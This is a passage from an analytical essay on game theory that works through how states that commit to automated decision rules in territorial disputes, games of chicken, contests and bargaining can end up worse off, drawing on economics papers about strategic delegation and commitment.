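A partial bonus works too. If A's machine gets a bonus of t for attacking, it restrains when p is above (2 + t)/3. A bonus of 0.5 raises the confidence it needs to restrain from 67% to 83%, and a bonus of −1 lowers it to 33%. If t is above 1, the machine attacks at any p, B sees this and also attacks, and each state gets 2. If t is below −2, the machine always restrains, which has the same effect as the fixed rule.

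A's rule of restraint is safe only if A is right about B's payoffs. If attacking alone were worth 5 to B instead of 3, B would read the rule and attack, and A would get 0.

### What makes a rival match or back off

The last two examples assumed payoffs that make the rivals match each other. Baliga and Sjöström asked which features of a real dispute would have that effect. In their territory game, each player can challenge the existing division by sending in its military. The paper sets out the conditions under which the dispute resembles a stag hunt, its standard case of complements, or chicken, its standard case of substitutes.

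Suppose each player holds half the territory and the two are equally strong. A player who controls a share s of the territory gets utility u(s), which rises from u(0) = 0 to u(1) = 1. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each extra piece of land adds less utility than the one before, so losing some land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. A war lowers each player's payoff by φ. If both challenge, they go to war and each has an even chance of winning all the territory. A lone challenger that meets resistance wins with probability 1/2 + θ, so θ measures the advantage of moving first.

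A player that is challenged will not accept less than it could expect from fighting. It holds out for a share η, where

u(η) = 1/2 − θ − φ

or gives up everything if the right-hand side is negative. The challenger demands all the rest, and the other player concedes.

Challenging therefore adds 1/2 − φ − u(η) to a player's payoff if the rival also challenges, and u(1 − η) − u(1/2) if the rival holds back. The player's own cost of challenging, which only that player knows, reduces both figures equally. The game has strategic complements if challenging adds more when the rival also challenges. Taking u(s) to be the square root of s gives these figures:

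| Cost of war, φ | Lone challenger's chance of winning a war | Gain if the rival also challenges | Gain if the rival holds back | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.21 | Substitutes |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.29 | Complements |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | Substitutes |

When war would cause small losses and moving first gives no advantage, a challenged player can concede part of its land and do as well as it would by fighting. It gains nothing by challenging a challenger, so the stronger reason to advance is the hope that the rival won't. If the first mover would win nine times out of ten, a player that holds back while its rival advances loses everything, so fear of the rival becomes the stronger reason. When war would cause large losses, the hope that the rival won't advance is again the stronger reason, because war is certain if both players challenge.

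When φ = 0.1, the change from substitutes to complements happens once the lone challenger's chance of winning reaches about 79%. If φ exceeds u(1/2) − 1/2, which is 0.21 here, no first-mover advantage is large enough to produce that change.

The shape of u matters as much as the weapons do. If the contested place is nearly indivisible, perhaps because national prestige depends on holding it, half of it may be worth much less than half the value of the whole. Baliga and Sjöström show that the game then has strategic substitutes at any level of first-mover advantage. A shoal that two governments treat as a national symbol fits this description well, which is some support for using the pressure example there.

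Baliga and Sjöström also trace how military technology has shifted the first-mover advantage. Mobile siege cannon favoured the attacker in the late 1400s, until new star-shaped forts with wide ditches favoured the defender again. By the First World War, trenches gave defenders the advantage, but people in Germany and Britain still believed attackers had it. A government that misjudges the technology could also misjudge whether a tough rule will make its rival back off.

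### Fear of a surprise attack

By these conditions, nuclear rivals should have strategic substitutes, because their wars would be extremely costly. But Baliga and Sjöström note in a footnote that in their model, a player that holds back never risks war, because it can always concede. If players instead feared surprise attacks that led to war automatically, high costs of war and a large first-mover advantage could produce strategic complements.

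They don't work this out, but the last row of the table shows how large the difference can be. Suppose φ stays at 0.3 and the first mover's chance of winning stays at 90%, but any attack starts a war. A player whose rival attacks is then at war whatever it does, so the cost of war no longer affects its choice. Attacking too raises its chance of winning from 10% to 50%, a gain of 0.40. If the rival holds back, attacking yields 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which is 0.11 less than the 0.71 that half the territory is worth. The game in that row, which looked like chicken, is now a stag hunt.

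To set its rule, a state therefore needs to know both that war would be terrible and whether the threatened side could still avoid it by giving way. The threatened side has time to give way when ships are closing on a shoal, but it may not when missiles are aimed at its own missiles. In the missile case, under the test, the better rule is one that visibly will not strike first.

Uncertainty about the rival also has different effects in the two cases. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that a few players have such low costs of challenging that they would challenge whatever they expected their rival to do. With strategic complements, players with slightly higher costs challenge because they fear meeting one of these, players with still higher costs challenge because they fear both groups, and so on. The paper calls this a "hawkish cascade". A similar cascade towards peace starts from the players that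 would never challenge. A state that publishes a rule of restraint tells its rival that it isn't one of the players that start the hawkish cascade.

### Advancing and standing firm

In the analysis so far, a tougher rule changes the rival's behaviour only by changing the actions that the rival's machine faces. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* that the usual distinction between substitutes and complements depends on the same assumption, that an early commitment has no direct effect on the rival's reaction function. He calls this assumption very restrictive.

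It fails in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a player can prepare for the crisis in several ways, including handing the decision to an agent who is less averse to conflict. If the player would otherwise have given up everything when challenged, such an agent only makes the player readier to advance. By the usual test, the player should choose the agent if the rival backs off in response, but not if the rival matches.

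But if the player would have given up only part of its territory, the agent will give up less. With square-root utility and a first mover that wins 60% of wars, a player whose war cost is 0.1 will give way as long as it keeps 9% of the territory, while an agent that puts the cost at 0.05 insists on 12%. The rival can't demand as much, so it has less reason to challenge. This is true for both substitutes and complements.

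A state that wants its rival to be less aggressive might therefore combine a mild instruction about advancing with a firm one about yielding. The single number t can't represent this combination because it rewards all escalation equally.

However, the source of an agent's firmness matters. An agent that values the state's own territory more highly may seem firm, but if fighting itself does little enough damage, the agent may give up part of the territory rather than risk losing all of it in a war. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of building settlements on disputed land, which makes the land more valuable to the builder. The extra value can encourage the opponent to make a challenge, and it can leave the builder worse off even when the game has strategic substitutes.

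Changes in technology can also turn one case into the other. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a powerful missile defence, which may change the game from substitutes to complements if its main effect is to make war much less damaging. A tough rule that a state had published years earlier to make its rival back off would then provoke the rival.

### Contests for a prize

When two sides spend effort to win an indivisible prize and neither gets its effort back, the reaction of the rival is zero exactly where the test measures it. In the standard contest model, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100 to both and x_i is state i's effort, state i gets

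100 × x_1/(x_1 + x_2) − x_1

for i = 1, and the same with the subscripts exchanged for i = 2. The best response to an effort of x_j is 10√x_j − x_j. Both sides spend 25 in equilibrium, and each gets 25.

A side that commits itself to an effort of either 36 or 16 meets an effort of 24 from its rival and gets a payoff of 24. The rival tries hardest against an equal and eases off slightly when the other side does more or less, so its effort hardly changes near 25. Possajennikov (2008) proved in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that committing to any other effort, large or small, can't raise a side's payoff in contests like this one.

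His proof covers contests between two equal players in which each extra unit of effort is no more effective than the last. Possajennikov cites a 1999 example by Baye and Shin in which small differences in effort have a larger effect on who wins, and commitment can help there. It also helps when there are more than two players. If three states compete for the same prize of 100, each spends about 22 and is left with about 11. If one state can commit first, its best choice is to spend 37.5. The other two then cut their spending to 18.75 each, leaving the first state with 12.5 and the others with 6.25 each. A third claimant to a shoal could therefore restore the motive for a tough rule.

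Delegation doesn't leave both states worse off in the two-player contest, but they still waste half of the prize between them. Wärneryd (2000), in *In Defense of Lawyers*, found a form of delegation that reduces this waste. Neither side gains by committing itself to delegate, but both would prefer a rule requiring each to use an agent whose effort it can't observe. Such an agent, like a lawyer paid a share of the winnings, has less reason than the client to spend effort, so both sides spend less.

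Software makes less effort only if a state programs it to. If both machines valued the prize at 50 instead of 100, each state would get 37.5 instead of 25. But a state that lowered the value alone would get only 22, so both would have to be bound to the lower value.

The balance disappears when the rivals are unequal. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that the favourite commits to more effort than it otherwise would and the underdog to less. The underdog backs off when the favourite does more, and the favourite relaxes when the underdog does less. The two sides are then in different rows of the table of reactions, which Fershtman and Judd thought could also happen with firms. In their example, one firm sets its price while its rival fixes its quantity. The first firm would pay its manager to sell more, and the rival would pay its manager to sell less.

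*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested part of this in a laboratory contest. Favourites that moved first spent more than they would have in the equilibrium without commitment, and underdogs often chose the best response. Together, the two sides wasted significantly more of the prize when one could commit first.

*A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* (Brandauer and Englmaier, 2006) comes closest to modeling two states that choose agents for such a contest. Two countries dispute a foreign-policy issue, and each country's median voter chooses a politician who may care more or less about the issue than the voter does. If the two median voters care equally and only one can delegate, that voter prefers to act in person.

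Suppose instead that the issue is worth 120 to country A's median voter and 80 to country B's. If both voters act for themselves, A gets 43.2 and B gets 12.8. If both can delegate, A sends the most radical politician available, and B sends one who cares less about the issue than its median voter does. If A's most radical politician values the issue at 1,000, A gets 76.8 and B gets 1.6. Total spending falls from 48 to 40 because the contest is more one-sided. A gains and B loses most of its payoff, so delegation doesn't leave both countries worse off.

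When two equal countries can both delegate, there are many equilibria. In one, both median voters act for themselves, and in the others one side is tough and the other is mild. Total spending is the same in every equilibrium, so toughness only shifts gains from one country to the other.

Brandauer and Englmaier show that when the countries are unequal, their model has no equilibrium without a limit on how radical the politicians can be, because country A always does better with someone more extreme. When a country sends a politician, its most radical citizen sets that limit. Programmers can write any value into an automated rule, so two unequal states would need some other limit, such as the point at which a state's rival stops believing that the state will keep the rule in force.

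## Does the loss arise in a game of chicken?

In the pressure example, a state that faced a tougher rule could choose how far to ease off. In a game of *chicken*, each side can only yield or stand firm, and both get their worst outcome when neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects crises between nuclear powers to resemble a multiplayer game of chicken.

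Suppose A and B have reached this point over the shoal. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they settle on a compromise worth 0 to each. If neither yields, they collide and each gets −10.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each side does best by standing firm if the other yields and by yielding if the other stands firm. So there is one equilibrium in which A wins and another in which B wins. In a third, each side stands firm at random 10% of the time. Standing firm (0.9 − 1) and yielding then both bring −0.1 on average, so neither side gains by changing. The two collide 1% of the time.

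### When the rules always bind

Suppose there is also a delegation stage, in which each state publishes one of two fixed rules, "yield" or "never yield". Neither state makes any decision after that, so the table for choosing rules is the same as the table above. The states are still playing chicken, but at an earlier date. Each would like to be the only one to publish "never yield", but if A expects B to publish it, A does better with "yield".

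A state's *concession payoff* is what it gets by giving way at once, here −1 when the rival stands firm. No equilibrium can leave a state with less than that, because the state could always publish the rule that yields. A certain collision would leave both with −10, so two states that understand the game won't both publish the tough rule with certainty.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite two 2009 papers, by Renou and by Bade and colleagues, for the more general result that when commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium outcome of the game with commitments. Those commitments rule out some of a player's actions, whereas the rules in the pressure example changed how a machine would react to its rival. That is why equal pressures of 1/3 didn't remain an equilibrium there.

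A bonus for toughness also works differently in chicken. Suppose A's machine gets a bonus of t whenever it stands firm. If B also stands firm, A's machine gets −10 + t for standing firm and −1 for yielding, so it still yields unless t is above 9. A smaller bonus doesn't settle which side yields, and a larger one makes the machine stand firm whatever B does. The threshold rises as the collision gets worse. If the collision payoff were −100 instead of −10, t would have to exceed 99.

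Timing matters more here than in the pressure example. If A publishes "never yield" first and B sees it, B's best reply is to yield. A gets 1 and B gets −1, so going first instead of second is worth 2 points, and both states have reason to hurry. If both finish their rules before seeing the other's, each has to guess what the other chose. A should publish "never yield" only if it thinks the chance that B is doing the same is below 10%. If each government believes it is first, both will publish "never yield" and collide, as Schelling's bargainers did when their letters crossed in the post.

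### Leaders who gain more from war

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, studied a similar choice in which the agents are leaders. Two countries face a possible war, which breaks out if either leader wants it. To prevent it, one country can offer the other a concession such as money, territory or control of a sea. A leader's *political bias* is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country does. A leader with a bias of 3 counts every gain three times, perhaps because victory would bring glory or power. A programmer could give an automated rule the same weights.

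In their example, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. The winner ends with 130 and the loser with 50, an average of 90, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war.

A leader weighs expected spoils of 20 (half of 40), multiplied by the bias, against expected losses of 30 (the cost of 10 plus an even chance of losing 40). The leader wants war if the bias is above 1.5. With a bias of 3, the leader sees an expected gain of 60 and an expected loss of 30. This leader also values a payment at three times its size, so a payment of 10 is just enough to buy peace. The table shows what the citizens of each country end up with.

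| | Country 2: bias 1 | Country 2: bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: bias 1** | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| **Country 1: bias 3** | 110, 90 | 90, 90 |

Two leaders with a bias of 3 fight, because neither will pay the other. Jackson and Morelli call this a Hawk-Dove game, another name for chicken, and conclude that one country will choose the biased leader and the other won't.

The payoffs match chicken, except that yielding and fighting tie for the unbiased country. A leader with a bias of 3 demands the most that the unbiased leader would pay, so the unbiased country gets 90 whether its leader pays or fights. A leader with a bias of 2.5 would demand only 8, so the country that paid would keep 92, which is better than war.

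Their Proposition 5, which has three parts, covers the case in which countries simultaneously choose any bias and neither is certain to win a war.

- An equilibrium without war always exists. In any such equilibrium, both leaders have a bias of at least 1, and at least one has a bias above 1.
- The peaceful equilibria are the pairs of biases at which one leader demands exactly the most that the other will pay.
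- Equilibria with war also exist if each country has enough to gain from winning. The printed condition compares the rival's wealth, multiplied by the chance of winning, with the cost of war. The calculations in the proof require the smaller figure of expected spoils, which is 20 in the example, against a cost of 10.

In the example, the peaceful equilibria range from biases of 3 and 1, with a payment of 10, to biases of 1.5 each, with no payment. In between are biases of 2 and 1.25, with a payment of 5. A slightly biased leader limits what the rival can extract by preferring war to a larger payment. The payments don't destroy wealth. Either one country gains what the other loses or the two biases cancel out, so both countries can choose tough leaders without both ending up worse off.

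In the equilibria with war, each country chooses a very biased leader only because it expects the other to choose one too extreme to buy off. Jackson and Morelli find these equilibria "somewhat less reasonable". They argue that a country never gains by choosing a leader with a bias below 1 instead of an unbiased one, and may lose, because such a leader may pay more than the country thinks peace is worth. If both countries rule out those leaders, no leader in the example will pay more than 10. Choosing a leader with a bias above 3 then brings only war, so neither country should do that either.

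This reasoning assumes that each country trusts the other to act sensibly. A leader with a bias of 5 would demand 14, and a country could still choose such a leader in the hope that its rival would concede that much. The tie also means that neither country would do better by replacing its own leader with an unbiased one when both leaders have a bias of 3.

If one country chooses first and the other sees its choice, only one outcome remains. The first country picks the highest bias that still avoids war, which is 3 in the example, and gets 10. As before, choosing in turn removes the risk that both countries choose tough agents.

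Uncertainty brings some of that risk back. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner takes either 40 or 60 from the loser, and country 1 has to choose its leader before anyone knows which. A leader with a bias of 3 wins a payment of 10 if the spoils are 40 but goes to war if they are 60. A leader with a bias of 2 always avoids war and wins a payment of 5 or 10. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that country 1 should choose the leader with a bias of 3 if the chance of the smaller spoils is above 80%, so it may knowingly accept up to a 20% chance of war. Country 1 still gains on average, and its rival bears the loss.

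In Jackson and Morelli's model, a tough leader benefits a country only because the rival can pay to avoid war. Without payments, citizens always prefer an unbiased leader, since one biased toward war would only start wars they don't want. The country that receives a payment must also keep its word. If it can attack anyway, and the payment has made it stronger, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In one of their examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war that a payment of 10 would not.

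### When a rule may fail to bind

So far we have assumed that a "never yield" rule always works. But ministers might override it, or the software might not act as designed. The following example uses the payoffs from the first table and does not come from a published paper. Suppose each state can try to bind itself, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. A bound state stands firm. If only one state is bound, the other yields. If neither is bound, they compromise and each gets 0.

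If both states try to bind themselves, each gets 1 with probability q(1 − q) and −1 with the same probability, so these payoffs cancel out. Both are bound with probability q² and then get −10 each, so each state's expected payoff is −10q².

If only one state tries, it gets q and the other gets −q. Trying is therefore always better when the rival doesn't try. When the rival does, a state compares −10q² with −q, and trying is better as long as q is below 0.1. For example, if q = 0.05:

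| | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 0, 0 | −0.05, 0.05 |
| **A tries** | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.025, −0.025 |

Mutual loss does arise in chicken when rules rarely bind. Neither state then has much reason to fear that both will be bound at once, so the choice to automate becomes the same prisoner's dilemma as in the pressure example.

When q is above 0.1, a state that expects its rival to try does better by not trying. One-sided equilibria return, in which the state that tries gets q and the other gets −q. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each state tries with probability 0.1/q. Each is bound 10% of the time, as in ordinary chicken, so each gets −0.1 and the chance of a collision is 1%. Each state tries one time in five if rules bind half the time, and one time in ten if they always bind. More reliable rules therefore don't change the risk in this equilibrium,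 because the states use them less often.

The loss is small while the stake stays at 1. When q is below 0.1, each state loses at most 0.1, and a more harmful collision lowers that maximum. If the harm from a collision were 100, trying would be the best choice regardless of what the rival did only if q were below 0.01, and each state would then lose at most 0.01.

The result also depends on what would happen without the rules. Assuming that the ministers would reach a compromise worth 0 is generous, because they face a game of chicken themselves. If they would instead reach the symmetric equilibrium of that game, each gets −0.1 even without the rules. Rules that bind less than about 2% of the time would then leave both states slightly better off, because a binding rule decides who yields without a contest. Between about 2% and 11%, both states would still try and both would be worse off.

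If the states try to bind themselves one after the other, and the second can see whether the first succeeded, there are no collisions. State 2 yields if state 1 is bound and tries if it isn't, so state 1 gets q² on average and state 2 gets −q². If state 2 can see only that state 1 has tried, going second makes no difference when q is below 0.1. State 2 still tries, and both get −10q² on average. A state that announces an automated rule therefore needs to show its rival both that the rule exists and whether it binds.

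### When the states also choose what to demand

The stake in that example was fixed at 1, but a state writing a rule can also choose how much to demand. Suppose a side that wins alone gets d, a side that yields gets −d, and each side still gets −10 in a collision. When the rival tries, a state gets −10q² on average if it also tries and −qd if it doesn't, so trying is better whenever q is below d/10.

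| Stake, d | Trying is best whatever the rival does if q is below | Each state's payoff just below that point | Chance of a collision there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.1 | 81% |

A state has good reason to keep raising its demand, d, because d matters only when the state is bound and its rival isn't. The rival will then yield as long as it loses less than 10 by yielding. Both states can therefore raise their demands until yielding is hardly better than colliding, and both then try to bind themselves at any q below 1. If q is 0.5, they collide a quarter of the time and each gets −2.5. With the stake fixed at 1, the symmetric equilibrium would give each −0.1.

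Yielding no longer protects the states from a large loss. When yielding gave a payoff of −1, it ruled out an outcome in which they were certain to collide, but if the rival demands 9.9, a state that yields at once gets −9.9.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, proved a result of this kind for two negotiators who divide a surplus and can commit themselves to a demand at a small cost. If attempts to commit always succeed, ruling out choices that no sensible player would make leaves three outcomes. One negotiator gets the whole surplus in two of them, and conflict is likely in the third. If attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, the one-sided outcomes that made chicken comparatively safe disappear, and the only outcome left has conflict with probability q².

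A simplified version shows why a slight chance that a commitment fails can matter so much. Suppose the surplus is 1, conflict brings 0, two uncommitted negotiators split the surplus equally, and each attempt to commit to taking everything succeeds with probability q. If the rival tries to commit, a negotiator who doesn't try gets half when the rival fails and nothing when the rival succeeds, for an average of (1 − q)/2. A negotiator who also tries gets an average of (1 − q²)/2, before subtracting the cost of trying, because they might be the only one to succeed. With q = 0.9, these payoffs are 0.05 and 0.095, so trying almost doubles the payoff even though it raises the chance of conflict from zero to 81%. The negotiator loses nothing more by ending up in conflict than by yielding to a committed rival, since both bring 0.

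If q is exactly 1, a rival who tries to commit is always bound, so a negotiator who also tries has no chance of being the only one bound. A negotiator who expects the rival to commit therefore does better not to try, since trying would only bring its cost. One side then gets everything. In the symmetric equilibrium, with a cost of 0.01, each side tries 98% of the time and they end in conflict 96% of the time. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that a very unequal authority relationship was the only workable alternative to costly conflict.

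Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, reviews the work since 2000 and identifies as the key finding that costly commitments that may fail can make inefficiency unavoidable. For automated rules, the chance of conflict, q², is worrying because it rises toward certainty as each state makes its own rule more reliable, even if neither rule becomes perfect. Raising the chance that each rule binds from 50% to 90% raises the chance of conflict from 25% to 81%.

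### What it costs to back down

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, whether a negotiator is bound depends only on chance. In an earlier model by the economist Vincent Crawford, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the negotiators decide. Each announces a demand and then learns privately what it would cost to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each chooses whether to stick to its own or accept what the other has offered. In the version Crawford could solve, backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole surplus is worth.

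Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reworked Crawford's model and found that if the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Suppose that chance is 20%, and both sides would otherwise demand half. If one side raises its demand to 0.6, it gets:

- 0.6 if only it has a high cost (16% of the time);
- 0.5 if only the other side does (16%);
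- 0.55 if neither does, because both then back down and share the overlap (64%);
- nothing if both do (4%).

Demanding 0.6 yields 0.528 on average, which is more than 0.5, while the side that still demands half gets 0.432. That side can raise its payoff to 0.48 by also demanding 0.6. Each side then gets 0.48 instead of 0.50, and they fail to agree 4% of the time. The incentives are the same as those of the unreliable rules in chicken, but the extra demand and the loss are both modest.

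Dutta doubts that the random devices in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model describe real commitments. It is easy to imagine a device that forces someone to stick to a demand, but in an earlier version of his paper he points out that it isn't clear why a device would force someone to back down whatever the other side did. If both sides have demanded everything and one gives up, the other would rather stick to its demand.

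In his own model, the costs of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the surplus, and both sides learn them, with a little error, before deciding whether to give way. A greedy demand then hurts whoever makes it. Suppose A demands 0.9 of the surplus and B demands 0.6, and backing down would cost either of them 0.2. Accepting A's offer would give B only 0.1, less than the cost of backing down, so B holds out. Accepting B's offer would leave A with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so A gives way. A could have had 0.4 by demanding no more than B had left.

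If both sides always face the same cost, Dutta finds that disagreement disappears, because each wants to be the one with the smaller demand. If their costs are independent, it disappears as long as high costs are likely enough, meaning that the chance of exceeding any given cost is at least as great as it would be if all costs in the range were equally likely. These results depend on the small error in what each side learns. Dutta gives an example without that error in which both sides face the same cost and still disagree.

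Automated rules could fit either model. If an override fails only for technical reasons, the chance of being bound doesn't depend on what the rule demands, and demands can rise as Ellingsen and Miettinen describe. If ministers can always switch the rule off but doing so would embarrass them at home, Dutta's model is closer. His example is the Indian government's dispute with the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Once rallies and polls had shown Hazare's support, both sides could see that he would lose more than the government by giving way, and the government backed down.

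Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015) lists the conditions behind Ellingsen and Miettinen's result. The commitments must be irreversible, possible only before the talks and uncertain to succeed, and making them must reduce a negotiator's payoff only slightly. In Miettinen and Perea's own model, commitments lapse after each round and the negotiators agree at once.

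Even when chance decides who is bound, demands may not rise much if negotiators who remain free can still compromise. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* assumes that commitments rarely hold and that two free negotiators settle on a price between their proposals. Both still try to commit, but they make only slightly incompatible proposals and almost always compromise. His example is the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who insisted in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues, but in July signed an agreement that crossed almost all of its red lines.

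In Tatur's model, the two sides' proposals stay close together because each one affects the final compromise. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the split after both sides fail to bind themselves is the same whatever they demanded, so asking for more never worsens a negotiator's share of the compromise. Tatur finds that as the chance of being bound shrinks, the division depends on how likely each side is to be bound relative to the other. If one state's rule holds 3% of the time and its rival's holds 1%, the first state can expect the larger share, other things being equal, even though both rules usually fail to hold.

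## Does the loss arise in a prisoner's dilemma or a war of attrition?

In chicken, no equilibrium left a state with less than its concession payoff. In other crisis games too, each state can secure some payoff whatever its rival publishes, and no equilibrium can give it less. Automation can therefore make both states worse off only if both were getting more than this minimum beforehand.

### How far a state can fall

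To find the payoff that a state can secure, take each rule it could publish and work out the worst payoff that rule could bring, given everything the rival might publish. The highest of these worst payoffs is the state's *floor*. If U_i is state i's payoff when it publishes rule a_i and its rival publishes a_j, then

floor_i = max over a_i of (min over a_j of U_i(a_i, a_j))

If a pair of rules gave a state less than its floor, the state could gain by switching to the rule that secures the floor, so the pair wouldn't be an equilibrium.

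In the pressure example where war is worth 0, a state that applies no pressure gets 0 whatever its rival does, so no equilibrium can give it less than 0. Each state got 0.111 without automation, so both could end up worse off. If they had been getting 0 without automation, no equilibrium could have made either worse off.

A floor can be very low, as it was in the game of chicken once the states could also choose what to demand. It also protects a state only if that state can still choose the rule that guarantees it, which matters below for rules that nobody can override.

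### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each state must decide at the start of a crisis whether to move missiles up to the border. Moving them is defecting, and holding them back is cooperating. State A's payoff is listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1.

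If each state publishes a fixed rule, "cooperate" or "defect", that it can't take back, the table doesn't change, so both publish "defect" and again get 1. This is a simple case of the general result that Chlaß and Miettinen cite on free and permanent commitments. A rule to defect guarantees a state at least 1, which is what it was already getting. Both states would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation, but they were already missing out on it before they automated.

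A state also can't gain by changing its machine's toughness. Defecting is worth one point more than cooperating whatever B does, so A's machine defects if t is above −1 and cooperates if t is below −1. B's best action is to defect either way. Whether toughness helps depends on how the rival reacts, and here B doesn't react. A machine with a positive t behaves exactly like A's ministers, and one with t below −1 cooperates while B defects, which leaves A with 0. To change what B does, A would need a rule that cooperates only if B's published rule does too.

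In the pressure example, the prisoner's dilemma was in the delegation stage. A tough rule was worth having only because each state's best pressure in the crisis depended on the other's. If the crisis itself is a prisoner's dilemma, each state's best action is the same whatever the other does, so neither has that reason to adopt a tougher rule. If a standoff is a prisoner's dilemma, then, that is a reason to think that fixed rules would do no further harm.

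This assumes that ministers would defect. They might manage to cooperate if they expect many similar crises and each side fears that defecting now would end the other's restraint later. Each state then gets 3 in each crisis, two points above the floor, so automation could leave both worse off. But A still has no reason to publish "defect", because B's ministers would read the rule and defect as well, and A would get 1 instead of 3. Both states can still end up with 1 if each expects the other to publish "defect", since neither then does any better by leaving the decision to its ministers. Neither is tempted to automate alone, though, unless it can hide its rule until the first crisis, when it would get 4 once.

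### The war of attrition

In a *war of attrition*, both sides suffer losses until one gives up, and the other side gets the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed it in 1974 as a model of animals competing for resources such as food or territory.

Suppose the two states' ships face each other at the shoal, and each state loses c per day. Both value the shoal at V. If A withdraws after s days, A gets −cs and B gets V − cs. Either state can guarantee itself 0 by withdrawing at once.

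A state can't plan to leave on a day that its rival can predict. If B knew that A would leave on day 6, B would stay until then, and A would have done better to leave on the first day. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state therefore withdraws at random. Suppose that B, if it is still there, withdraws at a rate of h per day. If A stays for a further short time dt, it pays c × dt and has a chance of h × dt of winning V. A is willing both to stay and to leave only if these balance:

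hV = c, so h = c/V

The same balance must hold for B, so A also withdraws at a rate of c/V per day. The probability that a given state is still holding out after s days is e^(−cs/V). Either state can end the standoff, so it ends at a rate of 2c/V per day and lasts V/(2c) days on average. Each state is as willing to leave at once as on any later day, and leaving at once gives 0, so its expected payoff is 0.

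With V = 10 and c = 1, the standoff lasts 5 days on average, so each state incurs an average cost of 5. Together, their costs equal the value of the shoal. Each state wins half the time, for an average gain of 5, so its expected net payoff is zero. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this feature of Maynard Smith's equilibrium rather unsatisfactory, because a contestant would do equally well by always refusing to compete.

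Even before they automate, then, the states get only the minimum they can guarantee themselves. If they program their machines to act as if the shoal were worth 15, which is a toughness of 5, each machine withdraws at a rate of 1/15 per day and the standoff lasts 7.5 days on average. The shoal is still worth only 10 to each state, and each wins it half the time, so each state's expected payoff is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5.

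Both states are worse off, but these rules aren't an equilibrium. Suppose only A's machine uses 15 and B's uses 10. In the equilibrium where both withdraw at random, each machine's withdrawal rate must make waiting and withdrawing equally good for the other. B's machine therefore withdraws at a rate of 1/15 per day and A's at 1/10. The standoff lasts 6 days on average and A wins 40% of the time, so A gets 4 − 6 = −2, while B gets 6 − 6 = 0.

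| | B's machine uses 10 | B's machine uses 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's machine uses 10** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **A's machine uses 15** | −2, 0 | −2.5, −2.5 |

State A gets 0 with the mirror rule whatever B does, and it loses with the tougher one. A state that publishes the tougher rule has therefore made a mistake, perhaps because its software overestimates the shoal's value. This differs from the trap in the pressure example, where each state had a good reason to toughen its rule.

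The war of attrition also has equilibria in which one state leaves at once because it expects the other to stay as long as necessary. The state that stays gets 10 and the other gets 0. Abreu and Gul (2000) note in *Bargaining and Reputation* that in every equilibrium, at most one side has a positive chance of giving up at the very start. A state's expected payoff is V times the chance that its rival gives up at the start, so at least one state always expects 0. That state has nothing to lose, so automation can't leave both worse off, whichever equilibrium the ministers would have played.

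### Rules that may never concede

The machines above could always withdraw. With a real rule, ministers might be unable to override it, and the rival might not know whether they can. Abreu and Gul's own model covers bargainers in this position. Two sides divide a surplus worth 1. Each has some chance, z, of being a type that always demands a particular share and rejects anything less. A side that could compromise can pretend to be this type, but after that it can only keep holding out or accept the share its rival's demand leaves.

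As an example, suppose that each state demands 0.6 of the shoal's value and that a settlement loses about 5% of its value with each month of delay. A state that concedes gets 0.4. If it waits one more month, it loses 5% of that, or 0.02, and it gains 0.2 if the rival concedes first. It is therefore willing to wait only if its rival is conceding at a rate of 0.02/0.2, or 10% a month. In teaching notes that simplify the model, Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the general formula for the rate at which side i concedes,

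λ_i = r_j (1 − α_i) / (α_i + α_j − 1)

where α is the share that a side demands and r_j is the rate at which delay costs its rival.

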